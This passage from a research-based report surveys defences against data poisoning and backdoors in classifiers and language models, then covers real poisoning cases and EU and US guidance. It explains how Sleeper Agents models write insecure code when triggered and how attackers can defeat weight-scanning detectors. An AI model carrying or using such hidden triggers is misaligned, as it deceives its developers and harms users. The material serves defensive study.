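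Testing for triggers directly is practical when they are subjects but not when they are arbitrary strings. If a backdoor works on 80% of inputs about its subject, five test inputs about that subject have a 99.97% chance of revealing it, so a developer could cover 1,000 subjects with 5,000 inputs. If it works on only 7%, a 95% chance would take about 42 inputs per subject. By contrast, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers. Rewriting the training data could help by removing most of the arbitrary strings. The list of subjects would still have to be detailed. Hu and colleagues' agents, for example, responded to one company's name in a file path, which a general test of software tasks would probably miss.

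## Training that limits poison, and finding it in a finished model

Developers who can't find poison in their data or expose it by testing can still train in a way that limits what a few poisoned examples can do. If the model is already trained, they can search it for backdoors and try to remove any they find.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) had already protected classifiers the way *COPA* protects policies, by splitting the training data, training a model on each part and taking a vote.

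Levine and Feizi assigned each image to a part by adding up its pixel values, dividing the sum by the number of parts and using the remainder. They also sorted the images and fixed the random seeds, so training on the same part always gives the same classifier.

Suppose 250 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 180 votes for "dog", 50 for "cat" and 20 for other classes. As with *COPA*, each insertion or deletion can cut the lead of 130 by at most two. After 65 of them, the worst possible result is a tie at 115. The answer therefore survives 65 changes if ties go to "dog" and 64 if they go to "cat". With $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the number is

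$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

or slightly less if ties go to the runner-up. A modified example again counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the "dog" answer is guaranteed against only 32 of them.

The guarantee holds whatever the poison contains. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers triggers that don't already fool classifiers trained on clean data.

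This reduces accuracy because each classifier is trained on so little data. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions that could be made with at least half the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
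| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Using more parts raises the highest possible guarantee but can lower the actual one. With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier learned from about 200 images, and the correct class received an average of only 88 votes, so a lead like 180 to 50 would be unusual.

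This defence works much better if the attacker can change only labels. All the classifiers can then share features learned from all the images without using labels, and each flipped label affects only one classifier. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 flips on at least half the test images. The FLIP attack needed only 300 flips to plant a backdoor in an ordinary network. However, Levine and Feizi measured the guarantee on ordinary images, and the vote may be closer on images with a trigger.

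A better voting scheme may not improve these numbers much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes $n$ clean examples to learn, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If so, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

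This is a problem for large language models, which need enormous amounts of text. Withstanding 250 inserted documents would require the winning answer to lead by about 500 votes, and so would take at least 500 models. If a developer split the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model 500 ways, each part would have 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original. The developer would also have to run all 500 models for every answer and find a way to vote on free text, where two good answers seldom match word for word.

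### What differential privacy guarantees

Differentially private training needs only one model. The usual method limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update, so that no single example can have much effect. Researchers developed it to protect people whose data is used in training, but it also limits the effect of each poisoned example.

The guarantee concerns the probability of an outcome over the random noise in training. The outcome could be that the finished model classifies a certain photograph as a dog, or obeys a certain trigger. If $p_0$ is its probability after training on clean data and $p_k$ its probability after an attacker adds $k$ examples, then

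$$p_k \le e^{kq}\, p_0$$

where $q$ is the privacy parameter, usually written $\varepsilon$. A smaller $q$ gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise. (A common weaker version adds a small allowance for failure, as in Liu and colleagues' guarantee for policies.)

The guarantee weakens quickly as $k$ grows, because $k$ is in the exponent. The table shows the highest possible probability of the attacker's outcome if that outcome would happen in 0.1% of clean training runs.

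| Poisoned examples | $q = 1$ | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 0.16% | 0.11% |
| 10 | No limit | 0.27% | 0.11% |
| 50 | No limit | 14.8% | 0.16% |
| 250 | No limit | No limit | 1.2% |

A developer would need a $q$ of about 0.025 or less to keep the probability below 50% with 250 poisoned documents. "No limit" means only that the guarantee no longer rules out a successful attack. The limited gradients and the noise may still weaken an attack, but a developer would have to measure that by experiment.

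### Reconstructing a trigger

Developers who receive a finished image classifier can look for a trigger by trying to build one. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes a backdoor as a shortcut from every other class to the attacker's chosen class. Neural Cleanse looks for this shortcut by searching for a class that the classifier will assign to any image after a very small change.

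For each class $c$, the method takes some clean images $x$ and searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x \ell\big((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot p,\; c\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the altered images get the label $c$, and the last term keeps the mask small. The method then checks whether one mask is much smaller than the rest.

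If the masks for ten classes have sizes 20, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, the median is 100 and the median distance from it is 10. A mask's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times the median distance, so the smallest mask has an index of $80/14.8$, or 5.4. According to *BELT* (2023), an index above 2 means the model is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor.

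That figure can be misleading. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that the search can get stuck before it finds a real patch. It can also find a pattern that works almost perfectly for a clean class, such as one on CIFAR-10 that looks like an airplane. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Neural Cleanse would have passed two CIFAR-10 networks with faint triggers, whose maximum indices were 0.81 and 1.65, along with a clean network at 1.32.

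If the developer finds a working trigger, they can put it on clean images, keep the true labels and fine-tune the network on them, as *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes. This gives the network counterexamples that ordinary clean data lacks.

### Scanning language models for leaked poison

A search for each possible output is practical with ten classes but not with free text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoided it by using the tendency of language models to memorise their training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour:

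1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. This often makes it write out poisoned examples.
2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of those strings before ordinary questions, and score how the model reacts.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

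The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. Attention weights from the rest of the prompt to the trigger's tokens are low, the model's next-word probabilities become concentrated on unusually few words, and its normal answer becomes unlikely.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would also get that result about once in 18 such tests. Someone screening a public collection of many thousands of models would need a much more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate.

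The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore such partial matches. They mainly tested fixed phrases planted through fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about poison in pretraining data.

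Triggers based on a subject are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage idea on a model whose trigger was an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 free outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. The test used one sampling setting, while the full scanner uses 510, so it may understate what the scanner would find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find a trigger based on meaning from a known planted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

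### Guessing triggers and testing them

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assumed that the developer knows which behaviour to worry about, such as compliance with harmful requests. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they added each of about 24,000 random tokens to a set of prompts and ranked the tokens by how often each produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

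Finding a trigger is harder than this result suggests, because Hughes and colleagues always included the planted trigger among the candidates. A developer could try every single token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase. When they used gradients to search for a trigger, Hughes and colleagues never recovered the planted one. The search found strings that made the model misbehave whether or not anyone had poisoned it.

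High success rates alone were also misleading. In one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so it meant nothing that the trigger ranked first. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such general weakness as a warning sign in itself. They could rule out most false candidates by measuring how strongly each one suppressed the connection between the model's weights and its usual behaviour.

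Someone who can only send prompts to a model has less information for finding a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested whether feeding each of a model's outputs back as the next input would eventually activate the backdoor. This method found triggers in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. In one of the six models, neither method found anything. The feedback method also raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. At those average rates, it would need about 137 rounds to have a 95% chance of finding a trigger, and the same number of rounds on a clean model would have a 21% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

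### Reading the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then scores each token by how strongly the difference acts on it in the early layers. These scores alone are nearly useless, because all fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models, and looked for the token that stood out most.

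In two small models, the top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. A related check flagged none of six clean models. But Khilar also built attacks that defeated the method. In one, the attacker left the early layers untouched during training, then added random changes of a normal size to them. In another, the attacker added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty. The method recovered none of these triggers, yet the backdoors from both attacks still worked every time.

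Both attacks require control of the training process. Someone who only supplies poisoned data can't freeze layers or change the loss, so the method may be more useful against data poisoning than these failures suggest. Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who constructs a network's weights can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. But a data poisoner has to rely on ordinary training to teach the model its trigger, and one theorist argues that a trigger that can be learned this way can also be reconstructed.

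Model size is a more immediate problem. According to Khilar, the US government's TrojAI research programme on backdoors concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and much less well on large, complex ones.

False alarms can also make a scanner useless. The one in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified all three backdoored models in a test but marked all five clean ones "suspicious". Developers could use it to prioritise models for further checks, but not to approve any. (Ordinary malware in a model file is a separate problem, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) leaves to conventional malware scanners.)

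### Backdoors that survived safety training

The simplest way to try to remove a suspected backdoor is to keep training the model on clean data, but this can fail. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built models that wrote safe code or gave helpful answers until a trigger appeared, then wrote insecure code or hostile replies. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training can make a backdoor harder to detect, because the model may learn to recognise its real trigger more precisely.

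Hubinger and colleagues had full control over training when they planted their backdoors, so their study doesn't show that a backdoor planted through a few poisoned web pages would last as long. In the later pretraining studies, some planted behaviour faded and some grew stronger. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the difference depends partly on how the attacker trains the backdoor.

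Later work on models like Hubinger's has been more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to detect when it is about to misbehave. They scored above 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5, even when their training examples contained no information about the trigger. But these classifiers can raise an alarm only after someone has used the trigger. The paper also reports that adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively, without knowledge of the trigger, when it was applied to internal activations instead of prompts.

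### Removal when the trigger is known

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared several ways to remove backdoors from two language models with 4 billion parameters each. Each model had six copies, each with a different backdoor that made it produce insults, refusals or code containing a secret key. The table shows average attack success rates in percent.

| Defence | Needs the trigger | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
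|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| CROW (keeps activations similar between layers) | No | 5.0 | 63.3 |
| BD-VAX (plants test backdoors to find suspicious parts) | No | 37.6 | 27.8 |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with clean answers | Yes | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7 | 5.0 |

CROW got a good result on Gemma, but it also cut the model's performance on ability tests by 14.8% and raised its rate of harmful answers by 19.8 percentage points.

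NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' own method, edits the weights without further training. It first compares the model's average activations with and without the trigger, which gives a direction $b$ associated with the backdoor. Removing that direction completely would also damage the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, because the two overlap. NEEDLE therefore takes $u$, the part of $b$ that lies outside the directions used for refusal, and changes each output matrix $W$ to

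$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}$$

Since $b^{\top}u = \|u\|^2$, $b^{\top}W' = 0$, so the new matrix's output has no component in the backdoor's direction. In one test, removing $b$ without protecting refusal raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points, while the full method raised it by 5.8.

Fine-tuning on triggered prompts cut attack success to 1% or less for insults and refusals but left it at 84–91.5% for the coding backdoors, so its mediocre average in the table combines two very different results. Kim and colleagues used general instructions for this fine-tuning, whereas NEEDLE used coding prompts when the backdoor concerned code. The gap between the two methods might have been much smaller if both had used coding prompts. The coding results also show that a developer who knows the trigger still has to train the model to ignore it in the setting where it causes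 harm.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) found that the internal features that detect a trigger do not always control the model's response, so finding them isn't enough to disable the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

### Defensive poisoning

A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, hoping this also removes the attacker's backdoor. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (January 2026), Kim and Lee tested this on models trained on poisoned instructions. They added four made-up triggers to the training data, each paired with a string of nonsense words. After training, they fine-tuned the model on 128 clean examples, with and without the made-up triggers, and rewarded it for giving the normal answer each time.

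The attacks succeeded 36–96% of the time in undefended models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Clean fine-tuning alone left success rates of 1–95%, whereas defensive poisoning cut them all to 3.7% or less. The model had apparently learned to process both kinds of trigger in similar ways. On average, 25–37% of the change that one kind caused in the model's activations lay in the main directions of the change caused by the other, compared with about 0.1% or less for random directions.

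How well the method worked depended heavily on the number of made-up triggers. In a smaller model, two or four triggers worked well. With one trigger, an attack based on sentence structure still succeeded 99% of the time, and with six, the four attacks succeeded 39–97% of the time. Kim and Lee suspect that too many triggers teach the model to react to anything odd. A developer who can't test against the real attack might not notice this failure. The attacker also poisoned 20% of the data, far more than in most realistic cases.

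Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested the approach on finished agents in 115 experiments with one 8-billion-parameter model. Planting a second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. In about 19%, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead, and in the other 25% the original backdoor remained fully or in part. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that remained. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs that completed this step, including 21 of the 22 that trained the agent simply to carry on with the user's task.

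An attacker can make this defence harder by planting several backdoors together. When the developer then planted another, it erased only 36% of the originals, though unlearning it still cleared 19 of 21. If the developer knew one of the attacker's triggers and unlearned that, 52 of 60 others disappeared. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% after a similar two-step defence, so the approach doesn't seem to depend on one team's settings.

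### Pruning

Pruning tries to disable a backdoor by removing parts of the network that the backdoor may depend on more than ordinary abilities do. Gu and colleagues' road-sign network seemed a good candidate because some of its neurons became active only when the trigger was present.

Pruning looks less promising for language models. Hughes and colleagues tested it on poisoned models with backdoors that suppressed refusals. Removing half of the attention heads cut average attack success from 21% to 10%, and removing half of another type of layer cut it to 7%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers negative were even harder to remove. When the researchers pruned 90% of the parts or weights, attack success rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while general knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

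### Retraining from a clean snapshot

The most reliable way to remove poison is to delete the poisoned data and retrain from a version of the model saved before the poison was introduced. This works well when the poison arrived late in training, for example in a purchased set of instructions, because the developer can keep the whole pretrained model. With a partitioned ensemble, the developer needs to retrain only the classifiers whose parts of the data contained poison.

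Poison in pretraining data leaves few clean snapshots. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first arrives on average after 0.4% of the run. A later snapshot may still be usable if it was trained on too few poisoned documents to learn the backdoor. After 30% of the run, for example, the model would have trained on about 75 of them, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100. The developer would still have to find and remove the poisoned documents before repeating the other 70% of the training.

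## Recorded cases and official requirements

Public reports of real attacks rarely give good evidence that somebody poisoned a model. They often show that somebody planted false data, or that a chatbot gave a false answer, but not that the model learned the answer by training on that data. Few developers would repeat most of a training run without such evidence.

| Case | Who acted | What they reached | Did a model train on it? | Did its behaviour change? |
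|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Spammers | Users' "not spam" reports | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Pravda network, 2024–25 | Moscow-based websites | Web pages and search results | Unknown | False answers, at least partly from lookup |
| Rabies story, 2026 | An anti-AI group on Reddit | Web pages that a search tool read | Not necessary | False answer from lookup |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Anonymous engineers | Pages that crawlers copy | Unknown | No known effect |
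| Chinese state media | Chinese government | Web text used for pretraining | Almost certainly | Yes in an experiment, probably in commercial models |

### Mass reporting against Gmail

Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder is not spam. Spammers can do this too, which lets them flip labels without being hired as annotators. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

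This is good evidence of an attempt because it comes from the filter's operator. But Bursztein did not say how many false reports got into the training data or whether the filter let more spam through.

Among other defences, Bursztein recommends limiting how much each user can contribute. Suppose 1,000 fake accounts each file 1,000 false reports, while honest users file 9 million reports and never more than ten each. The false reports make up 10% of the data. If the developer counts at most ten reports per account, false reports fall to about 0.1%. The spammers would then need 100,000 accounts to get back to 10%, though he notes that there is an active black market in accounts.

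He also recommends running the new filter alongside the old one on the same mail, and launching it only if it correctly classifies a curated set of attacks and normal messages. These tests should work well against a broad attack like mass reporting, but would probably miss a backdoor that lets through only messages containing one odd phrase.

Bursztein also counts some attacks on ratings as poisoning, such as a 2017 campaign in which 4chan users gave CNN's app thousands of one-star reviews. Those reviews lower the app's average rating directly, so the attack works even if nobody trains a model on them.

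### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, concluded that it was meant to influence chatbots rather than human readers (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). As evidence of intent, they quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

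NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, asking about each claim in neutral, leading and malicious ways. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither, according to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI.

At least some of the false answers probably came from lookup. The Ukrainian outlet United24 Media reports that seven of the ten chatbots cited specific Pravda articles and 56 answers linked to them. A chatbot that links to a particular news article has most likely just retrieved it. But about 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of those had no such link. Those answers could have come from lookup or training, and the audit doesn't show which.

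In May, NewsGuard's follow-up *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that the chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24% of the time. That figure includes answers that neither repeated nor debunked the claim, so it should be compared with the earlier figure of about 52%, not 33%. The chatbots may have improved, or the questions may have been easier.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, describe a smaller audit with very different results. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, repeating each one in several sessions in Britain and Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of these used it to support the claim.

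All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or new ones modelled on obscure Pravda stories. None came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have covered so little that a search finds mostly poor sources. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and not publishing the full set.

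The data-void explanation fits the citations well, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Someone who publishes millions of articles can fill a data void on purpose, or invent a story so obscure that no reliable outlet covers it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially.

Their results also do not rule out an effect from training. Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda, while Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Gemini may have found those claims on other sites or learned them in training. Asking the same questions with web search off would help show which, although the model could still have made up a false answer.

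### False stories that chatbots looked up

Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group founded in January 2026, post absurd stories hoping that AI systems will repeat them. By August it had about 46,000 followers, according to Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*. In one story, Donald Trump died of rabies on 7 June after Vice President JD Vance infected him. A site called WKNA49 then published the story as news, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*.

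Later that month, Search Assist, a feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, showed users an answer saying that Trump had died. The answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). DuckDuckGo said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and corrected the answer.

The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, attributes the false story to "poisoned training or input data". The evidence clearly points to input data rather than training data. DuckDuckGo says in its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and writes a short answer from what it finds. The false answer appeared less than three weeks after the supposed death and included links to its sources. Models may later be trained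 on the Reddit posts, but this case doesn't show that any has been.

*Poisoning AI Training Data*, on Schneier on Security, describes an even faster case. A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots repeated the claim in less than 24 hours. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly looked the page up rather than learning the claim in training, because 24 hours is far too short for a developer to collect the page, train a model on it and release the result.

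Companies have a commercial reason to try the same thing. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking forum accuse sellers of peptides and hormone treatments of covertly posting there so that chatbots will pick up their posts. Such posts could affect answers now if a chatbot finds them in a search, and later if a model is trained on them.

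### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, the service that supplies text and code with deliberate errors, was meant from the start to reach training data. It launched in January 2026. Website owners hide its links in their pages for crawlers to follow. The project's stated aim on its website is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An anonymous member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind it work for major US AI companies.

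Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many websites would join or how easily AI companies could filter the material out. Zhang and colleagues later found that most of the code would pass one set of published filters, but they did not train a model on it. The 250-document result doesn't show what such training would do, because those documents repeatedly linked one trigger to one behaviour, while Poison Fountain's errors vary and would have to outweigh a great deal of correct code.

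### State media in training data

The best evidence that real-world text has changed models through training comes from a case with no known attacker. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with CulturaX, an open multilingual dataset derived from Common Crawl.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, shared long passages with this news. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

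Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether models had memorised the state's wording. They took 20-word phrases typical of state news and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed 3–10% of the phrases, at least as high a share as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The models were therefore very likely trained on the text, though not necessarily on the original articles.

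Waight and colleagues measured the effect by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on up to several thousand Chinese documents, then giving it standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

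Llama 2 was probably easy to influence in this way because its earlier training data included relatively little Chinese text to counteract the new articles, and because the articles came at the end of pretraining. They might have less effect on a model that trains on plenty of other Chinese text.

The evidence from commercial models is less direct. Waight and colleagues report on the project's website that nine annotators compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which answer was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Chinese text produced without state involvement may also be more favourable to China, which would explain part of the difference. A wider test covered 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language. Models tended to describe a government more favourably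 in its own country's language where the press was less free, but this is only a correlation.

Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on training data best explains the results taken together. They believe this influence has so far been unintentional. If so, it isn't data poisoning in the sense used here, which requires an attacker who wants to change a model. A government that did want to change a model could influence its training data in the same way.

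### Confirmed attacks on training data

None of these cases is a confirmed example of someone deliberately poisoning an offline training set and thereby changing a deployed model. Microsoft's Tay changed because of what users told it, but it learned while in service.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a working backdoor leaves ordinary results almost unchanged and a company that finds one may prefer not to publicise it. Security teams are already preparing for attacks on agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's computer.

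### What official texts ask for

NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning is a voluntary reference work that classifies attacks and describes possible defences and their limits. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published more practical guidance, *AI Data Security*, with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. This guidance is also voluntary.

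Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires "high-risk" systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data. It also covers attacks on pretrained components, such as a downloaded network that already contains a backdoor.

| Pipeline step | What the developer should do | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Use reliable sources and record where data came from | May 2025 guidance |
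| Download and storage | Check hashes | NIST and May 2025 guidance |
| Download and storage | Sign approved versions and control who has access | May 2025 guidance |
| Data checks | Look for anomalies and filter out suspect items | NIST and May 2025 guidance |
| Training | Consider methods that limit the effect of poison | NIST |
| Finished model | Consider searching for triggers and repairing the model | NIST |
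| All steps | Prevent, detect and respond to poisoning | Article 15 |

The measures for download and storage are the most precise, because a hash either matches or doesn't, but they don't help if the data was poisoned before somebody approved it. Advice to use reliable sources is harder to apply to web text, as the Chinese articles copied onto ordinary websites show.

### When Article 15 applies

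Article 15 does not apply yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards meant to help developers comply are late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

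Even then, a system on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore keep using an older poisoned system without Article 15 applying to it. Spam filters and general-purpose chatbots would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 15 would probably not have applied to most of the products in the cases above.

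### How much testing is enough

None of the three texts sets a maximum attack success rate, a number of test inputs or an acceptable share of poisoned data that goes undetected. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and leaves measurement methods to later work, which the Commission is supposed to encourage.

A more exact rule is possible for a known trigger. A regulator could, for example, require 95% confidence that the trigger works on less than 1% of inputs. If a developer tests $n$ independent inputs and the trigger never works, the requirement is met when

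$$0.99^n \le 0.05$$

which takes 299 inputs. But such a rule would say nothing about triggers that nobody thought to test. A standard would also have to specify which behaviours and subjects to cover, how hard to search for unknown triggers, and whether the tester gets access to the model's weights and training data.
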